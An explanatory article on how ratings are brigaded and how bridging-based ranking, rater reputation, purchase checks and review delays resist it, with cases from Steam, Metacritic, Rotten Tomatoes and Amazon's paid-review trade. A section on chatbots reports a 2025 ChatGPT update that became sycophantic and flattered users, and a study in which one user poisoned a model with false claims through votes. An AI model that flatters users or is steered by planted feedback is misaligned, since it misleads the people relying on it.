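# Bridging-based ranking and rater reputation as defenses against brigading

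## How rating systems are brigaded, and two ways to resist it

A rating system combines many people's judgments of an item, such as a product, a film, a forum post or a chatbot's answer, into one score. Websites sort items by these scores, and shoppers and readers use them to choose, so changing a score can bring someone money or influence. Brigading is organised rating by a group that aims to move a score, whether its accounts are real or fake.

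Bridging and rater reputation both change how the system counts votes, rather than finding and deleting the offending accounts. An organised group then gains less from each vote it casts.

According to *Doxing, Sealioning, and Rage Farming*, a Dictionary.com guide to the vocabulary of online harassment, people often trace both brigading and its name to Reddit, a site of topical forums, where members of one forum would descend on another to vote its posts down. *Security threats*, a list of dangers tracked by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term only for coordinated harassment and lists influence campaigns that rely on fake accounts separately. *Brigading*, a glossary entry from IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, defines the term more broadly, to include coordinated upvoting and downvoting and floods of good or bad reviews. The broader definition suits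 a discussion of scores because the arithmetic is the same whoever votes and in whichever direction.

### Why an average is easy to move

Suppose 200 people who have used a product rate it on a five-star scale, and 120 give it five stars, 60 give it four and 20 give it three. Their ratings total 900 stars, so the mean is 4.5. Then 100 people who have never used the product each give it one star. The total is now 1,000 stars over 300 ratings, and the mean has fallen to 3.33, although none of the product's users have changed their minds.

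If *n* genuine ratings have mean *m*, then *k* one-star votes lower the mean by (*m* − 1) × *k* / (*n* + *k*), where *k* / (*n* + *k*) is the attackers' share of all votes. In the example they hold a third of the votes and the original mean is 4.5, so the mean drops by a third of 3.5, or about 1.17. Every hostile vote lowers the mean, and 34 are enough to push this product below 4.0. A product with 20,000 ratings and the same mean would need 3,334, so new and obscure items are the easiest to attack.

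The median, the middle rating in sorted order, resists brigading better. It starts at 5 and falls only to 4 after the 100 hostile votes. Each extra low vote shifts the middle by half a place in the sorted list, however extreme the vote is.

| One-star votes added to the 200 genuine ratings | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 5 |
| 41 | 3.90 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 161 | 2.94 | 3 |
| 201 | 2.75 | 1 |

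The median's protection ends abruptly once hostile votes outnumber genuine ones, because the middle rating is then itself a hostile vote, and the median is further from honest opinion than the mean. The median also doesn't help much with items that divide people. If 101 people give five stars and 99 give one, the median is 5, and three more one-star votes change it to 1, while the mean only falls from 3.02 to 2.99. Where voters can choose only "up" or "down", the median is whichever side has more votes. And if thousands of a shop's products have a median of 5, the shop cannot use the median to rank them.

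### Who brigades, and what they spend

How well a defence works depends largely on what the attacker lacks. Angry volunteers need little money, but their attack is limited by how many people someone can organise to spend a few minutes each. When they target a product, this is called review bombing. The product suddenly receives a mass of negative reviews, often from real users protesting about something other than its quality. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, points out that brigading messages usually come from real accounts, some with real names and photographs, and can be hard to tell from the uncoordinated anger that follows when a well-known person or brand says something controversial. A platform that deletes every sudden wave of criticism will therefore delete some honest criticism too.

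Paid raters are also real people, and the buyer's budget limits how many ratings they leave. In the example above, the buyer would have to pay for 34 ratings to bring the small product under 4.0 and 3,334 to do the same to the large one. Paid raters have no stake in the matter, and their accounts may have long, ordinary histories. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among the political influence operations the company investigates, which now contract work out to freelancers and to firms in other countries.

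The remaining attacker is a person or group controlling many accounts that pass for independent people. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts, after a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. A script can open accounts by the thousand, so most of the expense is in keeping them alive and making them look real. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that somebody had opened in scripted bursts and then left dormant. Its investigators think the operator was storing them so that they would look old and legitimate by the time a scammer used them, and that the people who created them were probably not the people who would have used them. Dormant accounts show no suspicious behaviour for a platform to notice. Meta found these partly through traces left at registration and partly through their names, which were machine-made strings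 of Hindi letters that no native speaker would use and that a more careful operator could easily have avoided.

Fake accounts are plentiful. Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion of them on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had found 99.9% of these before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

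Real campaigns mix these types. Social Media Today reported that Meta took down a network of about 300 accounts in India for mass harassment. Its members used their own accounts alongside duplicates and called on others to join in, so the campaign contained both volunteers and Sybil accounts. They targeted people and their posts, but the same method could be used against a film or a restaurant.

### Bridging: support from people who usually disagree

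Bridging-based ranking scores an item by the support it gets from raters who usually disagree, not by its total support. The system first works out which raters tend to agree with one another, typically from past votes, then gives high scores only to items that raters from different groups approve of. Once a group's approval is established, a thousand more votes from it add little, so the group can't raise the score much further by mobilising only its own supporters.

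The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and society who was then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. He set out the idea in a February post for the center, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). Within days, Clyde (2022) credited him with the phrase but disputed the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*. Ovadya's full version, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), followed in May and defined the term as "a ranking algorithm that rewards behavior that bridges divides". His later work with Luke Thorburn broadened the idea from social media feeds to any system that directs people's attention, including public consultations and discussions led by a human facilitator. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an introduction from the Catalan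 peace institute ICIP, draws on that joint work for its definition, which covers any method of ranking alternatives that helps build mutual understanding and trust across divides.

Ovadya proposed bridging-based ranking as an alternative to engagement-based ranking, not as a defense against brigading. Engagement-based ranking shows people whatever they are most likely to click on, share or argue about, which he thinks rewards politicians and journalists for being divisive. He illustrates the alternative with a toy network of two parties, green and blue, whose members react to four posts. When a bridging system ranks the posts for Igor, a green member, it puts the one post that members of both parties liked at the top, even though its author is not green, and the most divisive post at the bottom. Resistance to one-sided campaigns is a by-product of this rule, which may be why that resistance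 is only partial.

Suppose a system has two groups of 100 raters, A and B, who usually disagree. Item X has the support of 90 people in A and 20 in B, while item Y has 60 in each. By total votes, Y leads with 60% support to X's 55%. Organisers then bring in 200 more supporters of X from A's camp, which raises X to 77.5%. If the system instead scores each item by its support in the less favourable group, the recruits have no effect, and X stays at 20% and Y at 60%. The organisers could still draw level by adding 100 supporters whom the system places in group B.

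An operator with Sybil accounts can have some of them vote like members of B for a few months and then vote for item X. This creates synthetic consensus, which is apparent agreement across viewpoints produced by accounts under common control. Taking the lower of the two groups' figures also lets either side bury an item, even though it stops one side from promoting an item alone. If 100 people from A's camp vote against Y, support for Y in group A falls from 60% to 30%, and so does its score. Working schemes use subtler formulas (Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, fits a statistical model to all its ratings at once), but anyone who makes agreement a condition still has to decide how much power to give to those who withhold it.

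Ranking by cross-group approval also has a drawback when nobody is cheating. ICIP describes online dialogues in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders arrived at five demands that each had more than 90% support on both sides, which a simple vote count isn't designed to find. But the same article warns that people agree most readily on vague statements, so this kind of ranking can place platitudes above precise proposals.

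### Reputation: votes that count for more or less

Rater reputation is a weight on a person's ratings, earned from past ratings, identity checks or the trust of other users. To compute an average, the system multiplies each rating by its rater's weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. People with no record, or a record of bad ratings, have little influence until they earn more, so an attacker can no longer open an account and use it at full strength the same day.

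In the product example, suppose the 200 genuine raters each have a weight of 1 and the 100 attackers, whose accounts are new, each have a weight of 0.1. The attackers then count as ten people, and the mean falls from 4.5 to 4.33, compared with 3.33 for the plain average. But some honest raters are new as well. If half of the 200 are newcomers with the same spread of opinions as the rest, their hundred votes also count as ten, and the mean drops to 4.21. Giving honest newcomers less weight reduces their influence and makes the score more vulnerable to the attack.

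How well reputation weighting resists brigading depends on which record the platform uses to set a rater's weight. If account age is enough, anyone who stockpiles accounts is already building reputation on all of them, and attackers who hold aged accounts with a weight of 1 bring the mean back to 3.33. A history of accurate or useful ratings is harder to fake, because somebody has to do the rating. But the platform then has to decide which ratings are accurate, and if "accurate" comes to mean "close to the majority", people with unusual but honest views lose weight along with the cheats.

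Reputation does little against angry volunteers, since many are long-standing users with good records. Bridging works better against them, provided that their anger follows a line of disagreement the system has already identified. A crowd drawn from every camp looks like a consensus to the system, and may well be one. Paid raters with established accounts and mixed opinions are hard for both defences to counter. The two work best together against a Sybil operator, who must give each fake account both a convincing record and a convincing viewpoint.

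### Why the problem reaches chatbots

Companies that make chatbots also collect votes and use them to change how the chatbot behaves. Preference aggregation means turning many people's judgments of AI outputs or rules into one signal that guides a model. Developers usually do this with a reward model, which is trained on human judgments to score outputs, and then use its scores to train another model. In a common version, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers adjust the reward model until it scores the chosen answers higher than the rejected ones. It can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

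The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are a cheap extra source of such judgments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in training, the company has its model write answers, rates them using a mixture of reward signals, and makes highly rated answers more likely. For an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added users' thumbs to that mixture. It withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger, and it thinks the thumbs probably contributed to the change. Other developers use the votes less directly. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up and used its predictions to help select training examples, while the main reward came from comparisons by trained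 annotators. Either way, a vote can affect the answers other users get, and an attacker may need only a few votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) found that a single ordinary user, using only prompts and votes, could plant false claims in a model trained on user feedback.

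## Review bombing on Steam, Metacritic and Rotten Tomatoes

Steam, Metacritic and Rotten Tomatoes have all been review-bombed repeatedly, but they differ in who can vote. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, shows the percentage of reviewers who recommend a game, and only people who have played it through Steam can review it. Metacritic averages scores from 0 to 10 and accepts them from anyone with an account. Rotten Tomatoes shows the percentage of users who liked a film, and until 2019 it did not ask for proof that they had seen it. Review bombing is older than the sites' defences against it. Ribeiro (2026), in *Defusing the Bomb*, found the term in a 2008 article about the game *Spore*. Customers had filled the game's Amazon page with negative reviews because it needed an online activation key.

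### Captain Marvel and verified tickets

In early 2019 people flooded Rotten Tomatoes with hostile comments about the unreleased superhero film *Captain Marvel*. Ribeiro links the campaign to public statements by the film's star, Brie Larson. HuffPost reported that the site responded in February by no longer taking comments on unreleased films and by replacing the percentage of users who wanted to see a film with a plain count. Hostile users can't lower a count as they can a percentage.

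That protected the film only until it opened. On the Friday morning of its release weekend in March, it had an audience score of 33% from more than 58,000 reviews. Since a third of the ratings were favourable, BGR was wrong to blame trolls for all of them, but nobody could tell how many of the unfavourable ones came from people who had seen the film.

Rotten Tomatoes introduced verified audience ratings on 23 May 2019. Users who want a verified rating say where they bought their ticket, and the site checks their email address against the seller's accounts. If it finds a match, the rating counts towards the audience score that visitors see first. A second score, one click away, also includes unverified ratings. The system applied only to films released from that day on, and at first the site could check only Fandango ticket sales (Rotten Tomatoes, 2019). The site's announcement, *We're introducing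 Verified Ratings and Reviews*, calls a ticket "a strong indicator someone has seen the movie". Rotten Tomatoes still uses verified ratings and now awards a "Verified Hot" badge to films that score at least 90% from 500 or more of them, or 250 for a limited release.

The check requires people to buy a ticket before casting a visible vote, which was previously free. This should deter people who never meant to see the film, but not fans who buy a ticket in order to be angry. The check also shuts out some honest viewers, such as anyone who paid cash at the box office, and at launch it did not cover television series or streaming.

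### The Last of Us Part II and the 36-hour delay

Sony released the game *The Last of Us Part II* on 19 June 2020. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, reports that in the first days critics' reviews on Metacritic averaged 9.5 out of 10 and users' scores averaged 3.4. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021) give the fullest account of the episode in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, using 65,466 written reviews they collected six weeks after the release. Press reports said that the attackers had organised beforehand. They objected to the game's two female leads, one of them a bodybuilder, and to its same-sex romance, which trailers had partly revealed. After 40 days the user score had settled at about 5.7 on Metacritic, where 7 is typical.

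The lowest scores were concentrated in the first four to six days, and much of the recovery came from a wave of very high scores that followed. Some people who gave the game a 10 wrote that it did not deserve one and that they were cancelling out the bombers. About 70% of the English reviewers chose 0, 1 or 10. The 5.7 therefore partly reflects the relative size of two campaigns and is less informative about the game than an ordinary score would be.

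Cantone and colleagues found few signs of fake accounts. They searched the 51,120 English reviews for usernames made only of digits, near-identical names or texts, and repeated words or letters, and found 1,722 suspicious reviews, just over 3%. The search would miss careful fakes, and Metacritic may already have deleted others. However, 79% of the reviewers had no other review on the site, and the share was similar among the game's attackers and defenders.

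In July 2020 Metacritic began delaying user reviews of new games by 36 hours. GamesIndustry.biz's *Metacritic now delays user reviews until more than 24 hours* (2020) reports that the page for *Ghost of Tsushima*, released on 17 July, showed would-be reviewers only the message "Please spend time playing the game" until noon Pacific time the next day. A Metacritic spokesperson told its sister site GameSpot that the company had based the delay on "data-driven research" and on advice from critics and the industry (*Metacritic Will Delay User Reviews For Games*). Metacritic had earlier told Kotaku Australia that its moderators looked for unusual behaviour and removed reviews that broke its terms.

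Review bombers can get around Metacritic's waiting period by posting after it ends. About 10,000 of the English reviews of *The Last of Us Part II* date from its first two days, so the delay would have held back at most a fifth of the English reviews, and those reviewers could have posted on the third day instead. Metacritic still did not check whether reviewers owned the game, and PC Gamer's *Metacritic implements a waiting period on user reviews for games* called the site "still quite vulnerable". The delay also holds back honest early warnings. *Cyberpunk 2077* came out later that year with faults so severe that many people could barely play it, and buyers needed to hear about them on the first day.

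### Steam's chart and its off-topic rule

Valve, which owns Steam, first responded to review bombing by giving shoppers more information. In 2017 it added a chart of positive and negative reviews over time and left the score alone. It had considered locking a game's reviews during a bomb but did not want to stop players discussing what had upset them, according to PC Gamer's *Valve aims to combat Steam review bombing with new 'histogram' charts*. GamesBeat gives the example of *Firewatch*, whose page carried a warning about a high volume of negative reviews between 11 and 16 September. The game's recent reviews had fallen to "Mixed" while its lifetime label remained "Very Positive".

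In March 2019 Valve began removing some review bombs from games' review scores. Its statement, reproduced in full in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, describes the procedure. Software monitors every game for unusual review activity, without trying to identify the cause, and alerts a team at Valve. The team then reads reviews and discussions to find the cause. If they decide that the subject has no bearing on whether future buyers will be happy with the game, they mark the dates, notify the developer and exclude all reviews from that period from the score. The reviews stay on the page, and users can change a setting to have them counted again.

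Steam's labels change at fixed percentages, so removing a review bomb can change a game's label. A game with 1,000 reviews, 900 of them positive, loses the label "Very Positive" after 126 extra negative reviews, which bring it below 80%, and drops below 40% after 1,251. Steam is less likely to feature a game below 40%, according to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers. The guide also reports no correlation between review bombs and purchases. If that is right, the bombs do less harm than developers fear, and Valve has less reason to exclude them.

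Valve applied its off-topic rule to 44 review bombs in the rule's first year, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). Ribeiro collected Steam data between July 2024 and February 2025 and found 118 games with the off-topic mark, 16 of them for surges of positive reviews. The main drawback, which Valve admits, is that the rule also discards the votes of people who reviewed a game during a marked period for unrelated reasons, because Valve's staff cannot read every review.

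A later change made review bombs a smaller share of all reviews. On 30 October 2019 Steam began asking players for a review, apparently after about three hours of play, and the number of reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to 70,000. More reviews from contented players dilute a hostile crowd, but they can also hide real decline. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 21.6 million reviews of 315 games, using reviews written in the first two hours of play as a sign of change. Among reviews written just after the three-hour mark, a label with fixed boundaries like Steam's responded to 42% of downturns before the prompt was introduced and only 12% afterwards. Among those written just before the mark, the share stayed above 40%. Faults that developers themselves acknowledged lowered the overall score by 2.9 points after the change, compared with 1.0 before it, because they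 produced a surge of complaints. A review bomb is also a surge of complaints, so the prompt may reduce its effect less than the 12% figure suggests.

### Scores for each language

Some review bombing comes mainly from players in one country. GamesBeat reported that in 2019 Chinese players review-bombed the Taiwanese horror game *Devotion* after finding an image in it that mocked China's president. In December 2024, *Black Myth: Wukong* lost a game-of-the-year award to *Astro Bot*. *Wukong*'s supporters, most of them Chinese, could not review *Astro Bot* on Steam, which does not sell it, so they review-bombed *Baldur's Gate 3*, whose director had announced the winner.

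Since 2025, Steam has by default shown users a score based only on reviews in their own language, if a game has at least 2,000 reviews in total and 200 in that language. Valve says it made the change because translations, cultural references and network connections differ between regions. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* suggests that countering review bombing was also a motive. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 2,000 of them in Chinese, and 90% are positive in every language. If 2,000 more Chinese reviews arrive, all negative, the Chinese score falls to 45%, while other languages with their own score stay at 90%. A score combining all languages would fall to 75% for everyone.

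| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All languages together | 90% | 75% |
| Chinese | 90% | 45% |
| English | 90% | 90% |

English readers see no change in the score, while Chinese readers see it fall much further than a single combined score would have. PCGamesN points out that review bombers could get around the separation by language by writing in English.

### What software can detect

Two studies have trained software to recognise review bombing, and the results of each depend on how the researcher defined it. Coronado-Blázquez started with 513,250 Metacritic ratings of PC games and selected 68 games that critics had scored at least four points higher than users. These had 52,863 English user reviews. He labelled a review as bombing if it gave a score of 1 or less, then trained a program to predict the label from the review's words. It was right 88% of the time, missed 27% of the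 bombing reviews and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. But this definition also covers a disappointed player who honestly gives a 0, so the program learned to recognise reviews with very low scores, not organised campaigns.

Ribeiro instead took his labels from Valve's own decisions and worked on a far larger scale, with 103 million Steam reviews and the 89 episodes that remained after he removed positive surges and unsuitable cases. His program examined 30-day periods, and its most useful signals were a change in what reviewers wrote about, a change in the pace of reviewing and a high concentration of negative reviews. It reached an F1 score of 0.67. F1 combines the share of real episodes a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a program that managed two thirds on both would score 0.67. That error rate is tolerable in a tool that alerts human investigators, which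 is how Valve uses its own, but would be too high for a system that removed votes automatically. Since Valve's staff supplied the labels, even a perfect score would only show that the program's results matched their judgments about which complaints are off-topic.

### Protest and manipulation

Purchase checks do little to settle that question, because many review bombers are customers. Ribeiro found that established, highly engaged users drive most review bombs on Steam. In 2024 Sony announced that *Helldivers 2* players would have to link their game to a PlayStation Network account. Players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews on Steam within days, and Sony reversed the decision. Only people who had played the game could post those reviews, and the account requirement would have applied to every later buyer.

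Successful review bombing campaigns are part of the case for treating the practice as legitimate protest. Buyers have few other ways to pressure a large company, and a game can change after the sale. Cantone and colleagues add that review sites are places for public debate, where people may judge a company's ethics as well as its product. They warn that removing such reviews can confirm the bombers' suspicion that the site is biased. Ribeiro is wary of relying on the platforms' own definitions of review bombing, which may reflect the industry's interests. He also found that some campaigns spread hate speech while others opposed it, so a campaign does not necessarily have a good cause.

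Valve replies that a score should predict whether the next buyer will be happy, and that protesters can still make their case in writing. This is persuasive for *Baldur's Gate 3*, since an award ceremony has no bearing on whether the game is good. It is weaker for changes to a game's licence terms and for DRM (software that restricts copying), both of which Valve debated at length before ruling them off-topic. Valve reasoned that the average player cares little about either and that those who do care will read the reviews. Yet Valve calls complaints about business practices "valid feedback" in its guide for developers, and a single review still counts towards the score even if moderators mark it as off-topic. A complaint that counts when one customer makes it can therefore be excluded when thousands make it in the same week.

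In GameSpot's *Valve Is Addressing Steam's "Review-Bombing" Problem, Here's How*, Valve explains that scores usually recovered after a review bomb, and that where they did not, it believed the grievance had affected later buyers. These earlier findings suggest that a platform could test a surge of negative reviews without judging the subject of the complaint. It could set the reviews aside for a time and restore them if new customers make the same complaint. However, the score would not warn people who buy during the wait.

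Manipulation is easier to define by what voters misrepresent than by what they complain about. Steam's rules forbid using several accounts, coercing other players and accepting payment for reviews, all of which make support for a view look larger or more independent than it is. A *Helldivers 2* player who casts one sincere vote is protesting rather than manipulating the score, even if thousands of others do the same on the same day. Someone who gives *The Last of Us Part II* a 10 without believing it deserves one is misleading readers, although no identity check would reveal it.

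Cantone and colleagues propose two remedies that leave room for protest. The first is to let people rate a game before and after release and keep both scores, because a burst of new accounts would look more suspicious before release than after it. Rotten Tomatoes had instead closed its pre-release comments. The second is a jury of experienced users whose verdicts would determine how much each review counts. The platform would choose which reviews each juror judges, making it harder for a faction to use the jury against a particular game.

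### What bridging would have done

Bridging relies on past votes, but most of the English reviewers of *The Last of Us Part II* had no other review on Metacritic. A reputation system that ignored these newcomers or gave them less weight would have lowered the game's score, because they gave it an average of 5.15, while the 10,552 reviewers with a record gave it 4.63.

Even with full voting histories, bridging could divide players along the wrong line, because their past ratings might mainly separate people who like shooters from people who like strategy games. Suppose 90% of each group recommend a game until its publisher announces an unpopular account rule, and support in both groups falls to 40%. The bridged score falls from 90% to 40%, just as an ordinary percentage would. That may be the right result for a case like *Helldivers 2*, where the anger was widespread. But a dispute about an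 award could produce the same pattern, and bridging would not filter it out either.

Bridging is more promising when controversies recur. Coronado-Blázquez notes that people attacked *Horizon Forbidden West: Burning Shores* over much the same themes as *The Last of Us Part II*. If the same accounts rated several such games, their votes would begin to show a lasting division that a bridging system could use. But he found no political terms among the words most typical of bombing in his PC sample. The complaints there were mostly about particular companies, money, remakes and broken promises, which don't obviously divide players into permanent groups.

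Language offers a ready-made way to divide reviewers, but the choice of formula matters a great deal. If Steam scored the game in the table by its support in the less favourable group, everyone would see the Chinese figure of 45% rather than the 75% from counting all votes. Steam could instead lower a score only when reviewers in both languages turned against the game. That would have shielded *Baldur's Gate 3*, but it would also have blocked the 2017 protest by Chinese players who bombed *Nier: Automata* because it had no Chinese translation, a fault that English-speaking reviewers had no reason to notice.

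## The market for fake reviews

On Amazon, some sellers pay real customers to leave five-star reviews. A purchase check like the one Rotten Tomatoes adopted does not stop them, because the reviewer has bought the product. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the trade. The three researchers watched sellers recruit reviewers, so they knew which products had paid reviews and roughly when the sellers bought them. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred which reviews were fake.

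### How a seller buys a review

The recruiting took place in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020, He and colleagues counted about 23 groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews a day. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but others soon replaced them. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), which describes the trade from the reviewers' side, reports that agents do much of the recruiting. Three quarters of the reviewers in the study had first come across the trade through targeted Facebook ads, and on average they belonged to six groups.

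A seller posts a picture of the product and asks for reviewers. Anyone interested replies by private message and receives search words instead of a link, which makes the visit look like ordinary shopping to Amazon's software. The reviewer finds the product, pays the full price, waits about ten days and posts a five-star review, ideally a long one with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal, usually along with the sales tax and PayPal's fee. Sellers also offered a commission for about 15% of products, and it averaged $6.24.

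Amazon marks these reviews "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer did buy the product, and Amazon can't see the refund, which happens on another company's service. Of the reviews that Amazon later deleted from these products, 98% had the label, compared with 96% of those it left up, so the label didn't help distinguish bought reviews from honest ones.

### What the reviews did for sales

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests from the groups more or less at random and identified about 1,500 products. Sherry He and colleagues then tracked the products' reviews, prices and sales ranks on Amazon. Few of the products were new or struggling. When the researchers first saw sellers recruiting reviewers for them, their mean rating was 4.4 stars, slightly above that of competing products, and half had at least 45 reviews. Almost none came from a well-known brand.

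Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled and their average rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5. Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20. The higher ratings began to fade after two weeks, but the products still ranked higher in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped.

Sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these figures alone can't show that the reviews caused the extra sales. A better test became possible in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around the time of this purge. The researchers compared these with 1,307 products whose sellers recruited at other times, using statistical matching to make the groups more alike. Amazon gives its best-selling product rank 1, so a lower number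 is better. Relative to the 74 products, the others' rank number fell by about 31%. (The paper reports 45.5%, but its estimate is a change of −0.375 in the logarithm of rank, and *e*^−0.375 is 0.69.) The purge coincided with the start of the pandemic, which disrupted demand for many goods. However, when the researchers repeated the comparison as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared.

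After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings ended up lower than before recruiting began. Among products on sale for under 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some of those buyers may have been reacting to an inflated score as much as to a bad product, but they had still expected something better. This counts against the argument, made by some economists, that fake reviews could do little harm. They reason that if good products gain most from being noticed, their sellers have the most reason to buy reviews, much as they might buy advertising.

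Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on competing products. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, and the mean was over 100 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon acted, most sellers had already made their extra sales.

### The price of moving a rating

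A bought review costs the seller less than the refund, because Amazon passes on most of the price the reviewer paid. The seller loses the cost of making the product, plus about 17.5% of the price in sales tax, PayPal's fee and Amazon's commission, in categories where the commission is 8%. For a product that sells at $25 and costs $15 to make, one review costs about $19.40. An ordinary sale brings in $8 of profit, so He and colleagues calculate that each review must generate 2.4 extra sales to pay for itself.

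Suppose this product has 45 reviews averaging 4.3 stars and Amazon's rating is a plain mean. Raising the rating to 4.5 would take 18 more five-star reviews. The table shows what they would cost at three levels of production cost, and how long the seller would need to recover the money at four extra sales a week, the increase He and colleagues estimated.

| Cost of making the $25 product | Cost of 18 reviews | Profit per ordinary sale | Extra sales needed | Weeks at four a week |
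|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $439 | $3 | 147 | 37 |
| $15 | $349 | $8 | 44 | 11 |
| $10 | $259 | $13 | 20 | 5 |

The figure of four extra sales a week is a rough estimate. It overstates the gain by including the reviewers' own purchases, but it also understates it, because sales of these products were falling before the campaigns and would probably have kept falling without the reviews. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the number of weeks in any one row. Fake reviews are most profitable for goods that are cheap to make relative to their price, which may help to explain the one-star reviews that followed. Deleting the reviews late does little to make them less profitable. If Amazon removes nine of the 18 reviews two months later, the mean rating only drops back to 4.42, and the seller keeps the profit on sales made in between.

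The purchase requirement is much better at preventing attacks on competitors. A seller who wants a one-star review on a rival's $25 product must refund the reviewer about $27.40, the full price with tax and fees, and the rival earns the profit on the sale. The seller also shares any benefit with every other competing product. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), another study of the Facebook groups, found sellers buying only positive reviews. Sellers may arrange attacks somewhere more private, but at these prices they have little reason to.

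### Where posting is free

Hotel sites allow a direct comparison because some require a purchase before a review and others don't. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia and TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, while TripAdvisor let anyone post. The study mentions people on the freelance site Fiverr who offered to write a good or bad hotel review for $5.

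Users of the two sites may have different tastes, so Mayzlin and colleagues tested whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels whose owners, or whose neighbours' owners, had more to gain from cheating. They reasoned that an independent hotel with a small owner gains most, while a chain risks its whole brand if caught. They estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than a hotel with no close neighbour. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars, so six more bad reviews would be a noticeable increase.

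These numbers are differences between types of hotel, not measures of all the fraud on either site, and they depend on Expedia's and TripAdvisor's users feeling the same way about independents and chains. Still, fake negative reviews, which were missing from the Amazon groups, do seem to appear where posting is free. Expedia's rule has a loophole like Amazon's, since an owner who pays for a friend's booking gets most of the money back. But the friend has to use a credit card, which gives Expedia a name to investigate.

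Yelp, which publishes reviews of restaurants and other local businesses, hides reviews that its software finds suspicious. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used the hidden reviews as a stand-in for fraud and found that Yelp filtered roughly 16% of its restaurant reviews. Alabama Public Radio (2013) reported on an early version of the study, in which restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to give themselves fake praise, and those with more local competition might also attack their rivals. Chains cheated less. The study's weakness is that it relies on Yelp's filter, which must miss some convincing fakes and hide some honest reviews. Its results still agree with those from the hotels, where the researchers did not have to judge whether any particular review was fake.

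### Hiring a good record

According to He and colleagues, Amazon sellers who buy fake reviews recruit only people in the United States who have an Amazon account and a history of past reviews. Sellers are therefore paying for the reviewer's reputation as well as the review, and using that reputation once costs about $19 at the prices above.

Giving new accounts less weight would not raise that price, because the reviewers in the Facebook groups already have a record. Bridging would not help much either, because the groups recruit people who want free goods, regardless of their opinions. Their praise for a humidifier would probably come from every camp the system had identified.

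People can also sell an account outright. Meta found dormant Facebook accounts in Pakistan that one group had apparently created for another to use, and they look as if they were meant for this kind of sale. A buyer of aged accounts gets their track record and can reuse them without persuading the owners each time. A hired reviewer is harder to expose, because the account still belongs to a real person who also shops and reviews honestly.

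Hired reviewers are vulnerable to detection because they work for many sellers. Two unrelated products may share a few customers by chance, but it is suspicious when the same group of reviewers praises a dozen products. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* uses such links between products to find sellers who buy reviews, without relying on the wording of any one review. Amazon seems to use reviewers' records in a similar way, since the deletions in its March 2020 purge were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. If reviewers who are caught lose the weight of all their past and future ratings, lending out a good account becomes riskier, and sellers may have to pay more than a free product for it.

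### Reviews written by AI

A language model can write a plausible review in seconds, but this matters less on Amazon than on sites where anyone can post. The cost formula that He and colleagues use has no term for writing, because the reviewer writes the review as part of the deal. Even if the text were free, the seller would still have to pay for the product, the fees and the use of an account. On a site where anyone can post, writing is most of the work of faking a review, and AI can do it.

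Language models also make it harder to detect fake reviews by their wording. Mayzlin and colleagues describe earlier research that paid people to invent hotel reviews and trained software to tell these from real ones. The software succeeded partly because the real reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout. Mayzlin and colleagues objected that the paid writers had never visited the hotels, whereas an employee writing a fake review would know the layout well. A model given the hotel's description and photographs could supply the same details.

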